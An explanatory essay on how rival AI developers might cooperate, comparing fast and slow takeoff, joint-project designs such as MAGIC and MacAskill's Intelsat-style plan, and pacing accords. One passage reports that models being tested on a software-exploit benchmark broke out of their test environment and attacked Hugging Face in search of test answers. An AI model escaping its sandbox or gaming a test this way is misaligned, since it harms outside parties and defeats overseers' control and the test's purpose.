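# Cooperation among rival AI developers under fast and slow takeoff

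## Rival developers, takeoff speed and the arrangements open to them

A handful of companies, backed by two powerful states, are competing to build artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work people do now, and later work that people cannot do. Proposals for cooperation among these rivals range from merging their projects to agreeing on a limit to how fast they develop AI. None of these proposals would put one party in command of the rest. How much cooperation could achieve depends a good deal on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters have estimated that this could take anywhere from minutes to centuries.

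### The rivals, and why none wants to slow alone

A frontier developer is a company or state project able to build AI systems at or near the most capable level yet reached. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Those in China include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The newsletter writer Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten the Western lead. Governments also compete, by paying for domestic computing capacity and restricting the sale of advanced chips to rival countries.

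Many people inside the companies would like to go slower. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They said that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, which do not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

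A developer that slows down alone loses customers, revenue and staff, yet barely reduces the danger, because a competitor's model reaches the same level some months later. Financial stakes add to the pressure not to slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as fighting for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The article cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

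States reason in much the same way. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports, while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's development. The front-runner fears being overtaken during the pause, while the follower fears that a common speed limit will keep it in second place permanently. The follower's fear has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic's chief executive wants a slower pace but also insists that Beijing must not overtake the United States and its allies, and backs limits on chip exports to China.

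### From human-level AI to a decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work. On most accounts, AGI would lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build more capable AI, which then builds the next.

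That process comes in degrees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it has begun across the industry and has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. According to figures from inside the company reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Code shipped is a poor measure of research progress, and humans still directed the work at that point. In the complete form, an AI system would design, build and train its successor unaided. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links that stage to a greater risk that people lose control, because any fault in how they secure, monitor or shape one system could pass to the next.

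The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a simple model in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets it out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the system's own work is the main source of its further improvement, and each gain increases optimization power, the numerator of the fraction.

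An example in the same summary shows how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its labour, so its next improvement comes only about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did most of its employees' work, almost all of the 10 per cent gain would carry over to the next improvement.

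Rivals fear that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to dominate all the others if it chose to. The usual example is the American atomic monopoly of 1945, but an advantage can look decisive without being so. Readers argued over this example in the discussion of Bostrom's next chapter that KatjaGrace (2014) opened in *Superintelligence 7*. One held that the United States could have bombed its way to world dominance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived losing a few cities.

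### Two ways to time a takeoff

AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and adds that the criteria for deciding whether it has happened are generally ambiguous. Two definitions that try to remove this ambiguity measure different things.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a machine of roughly human level to strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The classes correspond to what people could do in the meantime. Over decades, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises the argument, governments can react and engineers can test slightly stronger systems one after another, but a few days is too short for either.

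Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), proposed an economic test of takeoff speed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling arrives without an earlier four-year doubling. It is also possible that output never doubles within a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. At 3 per cent, close to the world economy's current rate, doubling takes 23 years.

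A takeoff that is slow by this test would still feel fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. If human workers produce a constant 100 units a year while AI output goes roughly 1, 4, 11, 33, 100, 300, total output is 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400. The first one-year doubling is the last step, from 200 to 400. Over the four years before it, output rises from 101 to 200, which becomes a full doubling if human output grows even slightly. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, though AI goes from about a hundredth of human output to three times human output in five years.

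The two tests can also disagree about the same history. Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in two years, while regulation and cautious customers keep it out of most of the economy, and output then doubles within a year. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's test and fast by Christiano's. Now suppose weaker AI has already doubled the economy over four years, and AI then goes from human level to superintelligence in a week. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's test and slow by Christiano's. The second history is probably more dangerous for rivals with an agreement to keep, because they would have years of visible upheaval in which to negotiate, but whether the terms held would depend on what happened in a single week.

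*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* includes a proposal to measure takeoff speed by the time between capability milestones, for instance from AI that triples the output of research staff to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete. The textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* keeps the old terms but applies "slow" to takeoffs lasting months or years, which Bostrom calls moderate. Serious negotiations take months between companies and usually years between states, so for comparing agreements it is useful to split Bostrom's moderate class in the middle, counting takeoffs of days to months as fast and those of years or longer as slow.

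### Three things that speed does not settle

When takeoff begins is separate from how fast it goes. A takeoff that starts next year may be slow, and one that starts in 2050 may take only a weekend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for wanting an early start and a slow takeoff together, which assumes that the two can vary independently. Rivals have less time to draft an agreement if they expect takeoff to start early, and less time to operate one if they expect it to be fast.

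The smoothness of a takeoff is distinct from its speed. Researchers measure a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain, so *1.6 Takeoff* describes continuity as a measure of surprise. Progress can be very rapid yet predictable, or gradual with occasional jumps. Jumps are a problem for agreements at any speed, because a developer could unintentionally exceed an agreed limit in a single training run.

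People who expect very rapid change can still disagree about how far apart rival developers would be. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares the views of the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks the economy could come to double in a matter of months, but he expects no single project to pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky expects one system to outstrip everyone's ability to control it.

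The speed of takeoff changes how much a lead matters, where a lead is the time a follower would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. With a six-month lead and a ten-year takeoff, the two developers stay close in capability throughout. If takeoff lasts three months, the front-runner finishes it before the follower starts.

### What rivals could share, and who would decide

Rival developers could share very little, such as warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models, or nearly everything, including their chips and the companies themselves. A practical way to compare these arrangements is to ask what happens when one developer leaves.

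| What the parties share | What it involves | If one party walks out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Developers tell each other about failures and remedies | Everyone keeps what they have learned |
| Evaluators | Outside assessors get employee-like access inside each company | The others lose sight of that company |
| Pace | Separate developers hold to common limits on how fast capabilities grow | It can speed up at once |
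| Computing power | The parties pool chips, or count and cap them | Whoever has the chips on its soil keeps them |
| Model weights | Several parties hold the numbers that make up a trained model | Each keeps a working copy |
| Ownership | Parties hold stakes or board seats in one another's projects | A court can enforce the stake, if both sides answer to one |
| Benefits | Developers pass on revenue or access to AI services | The payments or the access stop |

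The rows on computing power and weights reflect a physical difference that is central to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Large clusters of chips draw a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers, so outsiders can detect them, count them and refuse to supply them. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one party can use a copy without limiting anyone else's use. A partner can in principle take back chips it has contributed, but not weights or a training method.

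Arrangements also differ in how the parties make decisions. In the loosest, a developer publicly binds only itself and hopes that others follow. Amodei did this in September 2026 by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators before any rival had agreed to the same, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon announced a similar commitment. Developers could then negotiate common terms as equals, each with a veto, though Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination to be legally difficult without government support. They could let a separate body write the rules, such as the international standards organisation that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for. Or they could enforce the veto by technical means, such as the multiparty control that Sastry and colleagues discuss, under which a risky training run goes ahead only if several parties consent.

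The main proposals combine these elements in different ways. In a joint project, several would-be competitors pool their chips, weights and ownership in one development effort, which they govern through a common board. Pacing leaves chips, weights and ownership as they are and adds only a shared limit on the speed of development, usually checked by evaluators. Companies could agree on the limit among themselves, or the United States and China could. Under shared ownership, the companies keep developing separately, but outsiders acquire a claim on the proceeds. Another plan is for everyone to stop first and build together later. Some people reject all of these proposals and think the front-runner should keep its lead and its freedom of action.

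### Without a single controlling authority

An arrangement has no single controlling authority if no one party or office can control what the others build, or stop them from leaving, against their will. A world body with power to command every developer and state would plainly fail that test, as would a single state or company that won the race and dictated terms.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can both prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or an agency that used a technological lead to keep everyone else from catching up. Bostrom sees attractions in a singleton, chiefly that it could end arms races. The main objection is that if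 a singleton goes bad, the whole of civilisation goes bad with it.

The term "singleton" also covers arrangements without a commander, however. Bostrom includes a moral code whose followers favour one another and penalise outsiders until joining is in everyone's interest. A pact among AI developers that worked perfectly, with each policing the rest, might qualify, although nobody in it would be giving orders. The condition here is therefore narrower than "no singleton", because it rules out only a commander and allows rules that the parties enforce on each other. A national government may even compel its own companies to comply, as long as it has no such power over other states.

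A joint project with a monopoly is hard to classify. Its members vote, and each may have a veto, so no single member controls it. But the project forbids everyone outside it to build what it is building, and it may soon hold a decisive strategic advantage over them. Whether such a project is permitted depends on details that its founding treaty could settle either way. Power stays divided if members keep chips on their own territory, hold copies of the weights and can withdraw with both. If everything is instead at one guarded site under one director, the director could ignore the members' votes.

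### Where the positions part

People who favour different arrangements mostly agree that an uncontrolled race would be bad. They disagree about facts, above all how fast AI would advance. If AI that builds its own successors would go from human level to superintelligence in weeks, the rivals need an arrangement in force before that process starts. If it would take a decade, they can start with a weak arrangement and fix it as they learn.

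Optimists and sceptics about pacing also disagree about whether a lead of several months would let its holder dominate, which affects how much a developer could gain by breaking an agreement and how much its rivals could lose by trusting it. Optimists think that rivals would keep their word if each could see the others doing so. Sceptics expect developers to defect, secretly or openly breaking the agreement to gain on those who comply, as soon as it is to their advantage.

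Verification, the means by which the parties check on each other, must catch a violation within the breakout time, which is how long a defector needs to turn the violation into an advantage that the others cannot undo. Inspectors who take three months to find a hidden training run are quick enough if breakout takes two years, but too slow if it takes six weeks.

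## One joint project in place of several

If rival developers merged, they would have much less need to inspect one another, because their engineers would train the same models on the same chips. Supporters of a joint project expect larger gains from pooling scarce staff and computing power, and from being able to slow down without losing to a competitor.

### The case for merging

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, compares AI development today to a world where one person constructs each building without the time or expertise to do it well, while leading architects warn that a mistake could kill everyone. He points out that the industry's best security engineer and best safety engineer each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced AI. The companies often surprise each other when they publish, which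 suggests that their technical secrets only partly overlap, and none of them owns most of the relevant chips. A merged project would therefore probably be ahead of any developer left outside it.

Brundage thinks that a project so far ahead of everyone else, unlike a company that slows down alone today, could stop without a small rival overtaking it, even if the rival ignored safety altogether. He also argues from fairness that because superintelligence would put everyone at risk, everyone should get some of the benefit and some say in the decisions. Brundage calls this "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities".

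Pooling everything at once would be reckless, since a thief could then take the combined work of the whole industry. In Brundage's plan, the partners first develop chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft. They then pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They wait until after that to combine computing power and algorithms to go well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they distribute weaker versions of the result around the world. The partners could build trust in small steps, with one company committing 1 per cent of its chips, a second matching it, the first going to 3 per cent, and so on. If they tripled their stakes every quarter, they would reach 81 per cent after a year. That is quick enough for a slow takeoff, but for a fast one they would have to begin well beforehand.

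### What a few months would be worth

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the boldest claim about timing in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research group Forethought. He argues that even a short-lived monopoly on AGI would let its holder slow down during an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid recursive self-improvement. Being able to pause for just a few months at a time, he writes, could be "hugely valuable".

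Those months would allow more safety research than the same months today, because AI systems could by then do the research themselves. If they worked ten times as fast as the human staff had, a three-month pause would allow as much research as thirty months had before. A pause also makes more difference to a short takeoff. Three months would lengthen a six-month takeoff by half, but a ten-year takeoff by only 2.5 per cent.

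MacAskill would accept an earlier AGI in exchange for this control. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it was decisively ahead and free to stop and start. The risk is that the project's leaders would then choose not to pause, in which case they would only have brought the danger forward. MacAskill does not estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk, and has become more hesitant about an international project since first drafting the plan. One reason is a growing suspicion that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, which would mean a slower takeoff and a weaker case for merging.

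Brundage adds that the number and competence of outsiders limit how long a project can slow down. If nothing leaked, a project nine months ahead of its closest rival could pause for three months and still be six months ahead, but three such pauses would use up its lead.

Someone inside the project must also have the power to halt it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how this could work in a project run by the US government. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse a new training run. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities well before these reached the level that requires a pause. The paper models urgent reports on CRITIC, a US intelligence alert system that in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House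 from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### Four designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest design, a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Several other proposals, including Brundage's, are called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member countries jointly build and run expensive instruments. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, drew up a European version for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. MacAskill modelled his proposal on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

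| | MAGIC | Brundage's CERN for AI | European CERN for AI | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states, perhaps with the US and China as champions | Companies and countries, with the US in early and eventually everyone | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others can buy in |
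| Votes | Not specified | Open, perhaps with some decisions for randomly chosen people | One representative per country, with votes partly weighted by investment | In proportion to equity, with 52 per cent for the US |
| Ownership and benefits | Benefits for all signatories | Commercial terms open; weaker models for the whole world | Public control, with some intellectual property for private partners | Profits for investors, and 10 per cent of equity for countries that comply |
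| Computing power | One site in a neutral country such as Singapore | One or more secure sites | Hubs in member countries | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
| Security | No internet connection; vetted staff in separate compartments | The highest recognised level, before partners pool capabilities | Sensitive work for full members only | Encrypted model weights, split among the founders |
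| Development outside | Illegal above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run | No ban at first | No ban | Members need permission above 10²⁷ operations; other countries that exceed it lose benefits and AI trade |

The European design would give Europe trustworthy AI of its own rather than merge the leading rivals. Petropoulos and colleagues think the world needs several centres of innovation. They put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Such an institution might make useful safety discoveries, but it would add a competitor to the race and is unlikely to gain a lead that would let it pause. The real CERN has agreed to a far narrower project. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that in October 2026 CERN signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral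 to build a model for collider physics, with no published budget or timetable.

### How Intelsat divided shares and votes

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and a network imposed by Washington would have undermined that. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the arrangement. Members invested capital and paid for the satellite service they used, and they received a return on their investment and free access to the technology. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

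A country's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5 per cent fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

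Suppose the United States wants to award a contract that all the European members oppose. Canada, Australia and Japan, which together hold 8.5 per cent of the votes, support it. The motion has 68.6 per cent but needs 72.6, so it fails unless European countries with another 4 per cent change sides. After 60 days the threshold drops to 68.6 per cent and the motion passes, so the Europeans can delay the contract by two months but can't stop it. If Japan opposed it too, the United States would need at least one European vote to make up the difference. On important decisions outside the 60-day rule, a united Europe could block the Americans indefinitely. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

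The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. They expected the American technological lead to shrink, and waiting did get them better terms. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the US share at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT.

MacAskill's draft treaty is also temporary, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Whether this would protect the weaker members depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasted ten years, they could renegotiate halfway through, before the outcome was settled. If it lasted ten weeks, a project in which the United States had most of the votes would have controlled superintelligence for more than four years by the deadline. Forethought acknowledges that the US would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow.

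### Who would control the project

The most serious objection to a joint project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies check one another, and a monopoly would remove that check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that competition helps prevent such concentration and many companies should be able to succeed.

MacAskill agrees that a joint project would be more open to abuse of power than well-regulated private companies. But the alternative might be a project run by the US government alone, which would be worse. Every country in a coalition has reason to fear domination by the others and would insist on checks and balances. The allies would also have bargaining power, because American chips depend on equipment from the Dutch company ASML and a few other foreign suppliers.

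The checks in MacAskill's own plan are weaker than they first appear. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and could settle ordinary questions by itself. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. If all of them sided with the United States, they would have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so a single refusal could force the United States to seek votes from outside the founders.

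But another 23 per cent of the equity is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, and companies get no votes. Until someone buys that equity, or if companies buy all of it, only 77 per cent carries votes. The United States then holds 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, which is enough for a two-thirds majority without any ally. The treaty could prevent this by counting the missing votes in the total. Otherwise the only check left would be the requirement that six founders agree, which the draft treaty text omits. Pausing is also not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could decide alone whether to stop training, within whatever safety policy two-thirds of the votes had approved.

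MacAskill also proposes that leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches for the data centres, and that decrypting the model weights require six of the nine founders. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, can enforce the second rule. The project would hide the key as one of six unknown numbers in the equation of a curve, and give each founder one point on that curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the equation, and with it the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders would learn nothing about it.

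This protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, the project has to decrypt them, and half of its chips would be on American soil. The kill switches are meant for the case where the US government seizes the data centres while the weights are decrypted. MacAskill admits that the US government might well refuse the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owned, so the US would keep its own.

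Brundage would rely more on people inside the project. Everyone should know who can change the AI's goals, staff should be able to expose false statements by their leaders, and the members should remove those leaders if necessary. This would help against an ambitious director, but less against a host government with troops.

The objection is strongest if takeoff is slow. Several developers would then probably stay close in capability, and merging them would create a monopoly that might otherwise never exist. In a fast takeoff, the race might leave one company or state in control, and even a joint project with a badly designed vote would be better than that.

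### Leaks and bureaucracy

A project with more members has more people who could steal from it, and every stolen secret shortens its lead and therefore how long it can pause. Hausenloy and colleagues would open participation in the ban to all but give only a few people access to the most advanced research. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements and face prison for breaking them. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed details of the bomb to Moscow.

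Brundage suggests giving each group only part of the technical knowledge, so that no single defector could take everything. But too much secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to trust the project. MacAskill thinks one project with government protection could be harder to steal from than several private companies. That seems plausible if the companies stop their separate work, since thieves would have fewer targets.

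The proponents worry at least as much about bureaucracy. MacAskill warns that a clumsy project could fall behind its competitors, or lose control of its AI through incompetence. Petropoulos and colleagues cite EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, which managed to recruit only 21 additional staff in 2023, bringing its total to 36. They would let their institution pay competitive salaries, limit politicians to the most important decisions, and require managers to get the board's permission before adding layers of hierarchy. MacAskill would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AI, much as Intelsat hired satellite builders. Intelsat reached every continent within five years of its founding, so a technical project can move quickly under shared ownership.

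A board overseeing AI may have much less time. In the European design, the board would receive quarterly reports, and a ten-week takeoff could start and finish between two of them. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that members agree in advance which capabilities should trigger extra oversight and what form it should take. This would settle the slow political argument before an emergency began, but only for dangers the members had foreseen.

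### Developers who stay outside

Merging ends the race only if nobody outside continues it. Under MAGIC, signatories would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the limit, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that refused to join. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to this. They also expect better algorithms to allow dangerous models to be trained with less computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time. But MacAskill's limit, published just over two years later, is a thousand times higher. A limit that suits one generation of models can evidently look outdated soon, so members would have to keep agreeing on new ones.

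MacAskill would offer countries incentives to comply. Those that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that no one would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. They would receive 10 per cent of the equity in total, half of it divided equally and half according to population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent. It could also buy some of the 23 per cent on sale, but would still have far fewer votes than the United States. It is hard to imagine China giving up its own frontier AI for that unless it expected to lose the race badly. Some people would rather exclude China and cooperate only with allies.

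Brundage's version could start without a ban. The project would draw on ideas from all over the world while letting out few of its own, and intelligence agencies would watch for serious competitors. The closest precedent, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the United States proposed in 1946, failed. Brundage sees two differences that might help this time: AI began in private companies rather than in the military, and advanced chips depend on a very small number of suppliers. But China is building its own supply chain, and Brundage thinks it could compete more directly within several years.

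Even a huge lead would not protect against every outsider, because some capabilities, such as designing new biological weapons, are dangerous however far ahead the project is. Brundage proposes using the project's own AI to strengthen defences, along with physical protection against disease.

Political support may come too late as well. MacAskill expects governments to make far greater concessions if they believe an intelligence explosion is possible, but thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. If so, a fast takeoff would leave them almost no time to merge projects once they had the strongest reason to do it.

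### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Companies could also combine their efforts without a treaty. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

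Two years' warning would be plenty, even for a fast takeoff, if OpenAI recognised when the two years had begun. But OpenAI would itself judge the odds and decide whether the other project deserved its help. The clause does not oblige it to merge ownership or hand over its chips, and other developers promise nothing in return.

The clause is still in the charter, but it does not appear in Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026). There he says only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further. He neither repeats the promise nor withdraws it, so the documents do not quite establish Euronews's (2026) conclusion that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

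The promise may already be irrelevant, since it applies only if another project approaches AGI before OpenAI does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" and said that, personally, "I do think we're there". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* objects that the launch materials did not show that Astra met the charter's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Brockman is right, no rival can get there first and the clause has lapsed, but if Astra falls short of the charter's definition, OpenAI could still have to honour it.

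A full merger of the leading companies has at least been discussed. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, reports that Altman described a union of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as one possible endgame. About six weeks later, OpenAI published its statement in favour of many successful companies. Brundage suspects that even a partial merger would need special permission from governments, because competition law makes no exception for safety.

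## Companies that stay separate and agree on a pace

Under a pacing agreement, unlike a merger, the companies remain competitors, but none of them gains by skipping safety work. Suppose two companies could each release a new model in March, or test it for three months and release it in June. If only one tests, its competitor has the better product for three months. If both test, they both earn less that spring, but neither falls behind, and they still compete on price and quality.

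OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It did so at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to comparable standards.

Competition sometimes rewards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It works best for the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

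### From a staff petition to a presidential accord

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July agreed on little beyond its text. The statement soon passed 1,200 signatures (Fortune, 2026), and some signatories added comments. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis.

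That summer, models that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had concluded that it might hold the test answers. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

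In his September essay, Amodei also argued that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. He thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to learn about later dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. Training would continue, but each company would take adequate time to make its models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had.

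The essay appeared at 10 a.m. on 12 September. By 7 p.m. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be, though none of the three said how much slower.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes the chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they promised:

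1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method.

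The accord also does not limit pace, so a company could put all four layers in place and still double its speed. A November review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's speed had roughly doubled within a year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR was still carrying out the review when Amodei called for a slower pace. The most useful part of the accord for pacing may be a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, since it gives the companies a chance to negotiate stricter terms.

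### Thresholds and limits on computing power

Both Amodei and OpenAI published stricter proposals on 30 November. Amodei wants a law with five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared industry standards instead. The standards would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and the limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman would keep some limit even on perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something they could not understand.

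Both plans use capability thresholds. Regulators or companies choose a measure of capability, set a level on it, and specify the safeguards a developer needs before going past that level. A developer that reaches the level without the safeguards has to stop and build them. One that finishes its safety work early can go ahead, so safety research would give a company a head start over its rivals.

In principle, a threshold works at any speed of takeoff. If capabilities grew slowly, developers might have the safeguards ready years in advance and never need to stop, whereas if capabilities shot up in a week, developers would reach the threshold that week and then have to wait. Sudden jumps within a training run would still be a problem, and developers would have to agree on where to set the threshold. So far they have few specific proposals to discuss. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar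 la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no values and would leave them to a qualified agency. Altman and Brockman give none either, though they want the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

A limit on computing power is easier to define and check, but it has to fall as algorithms improve. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow models that would have required eight times the limit when it was set.

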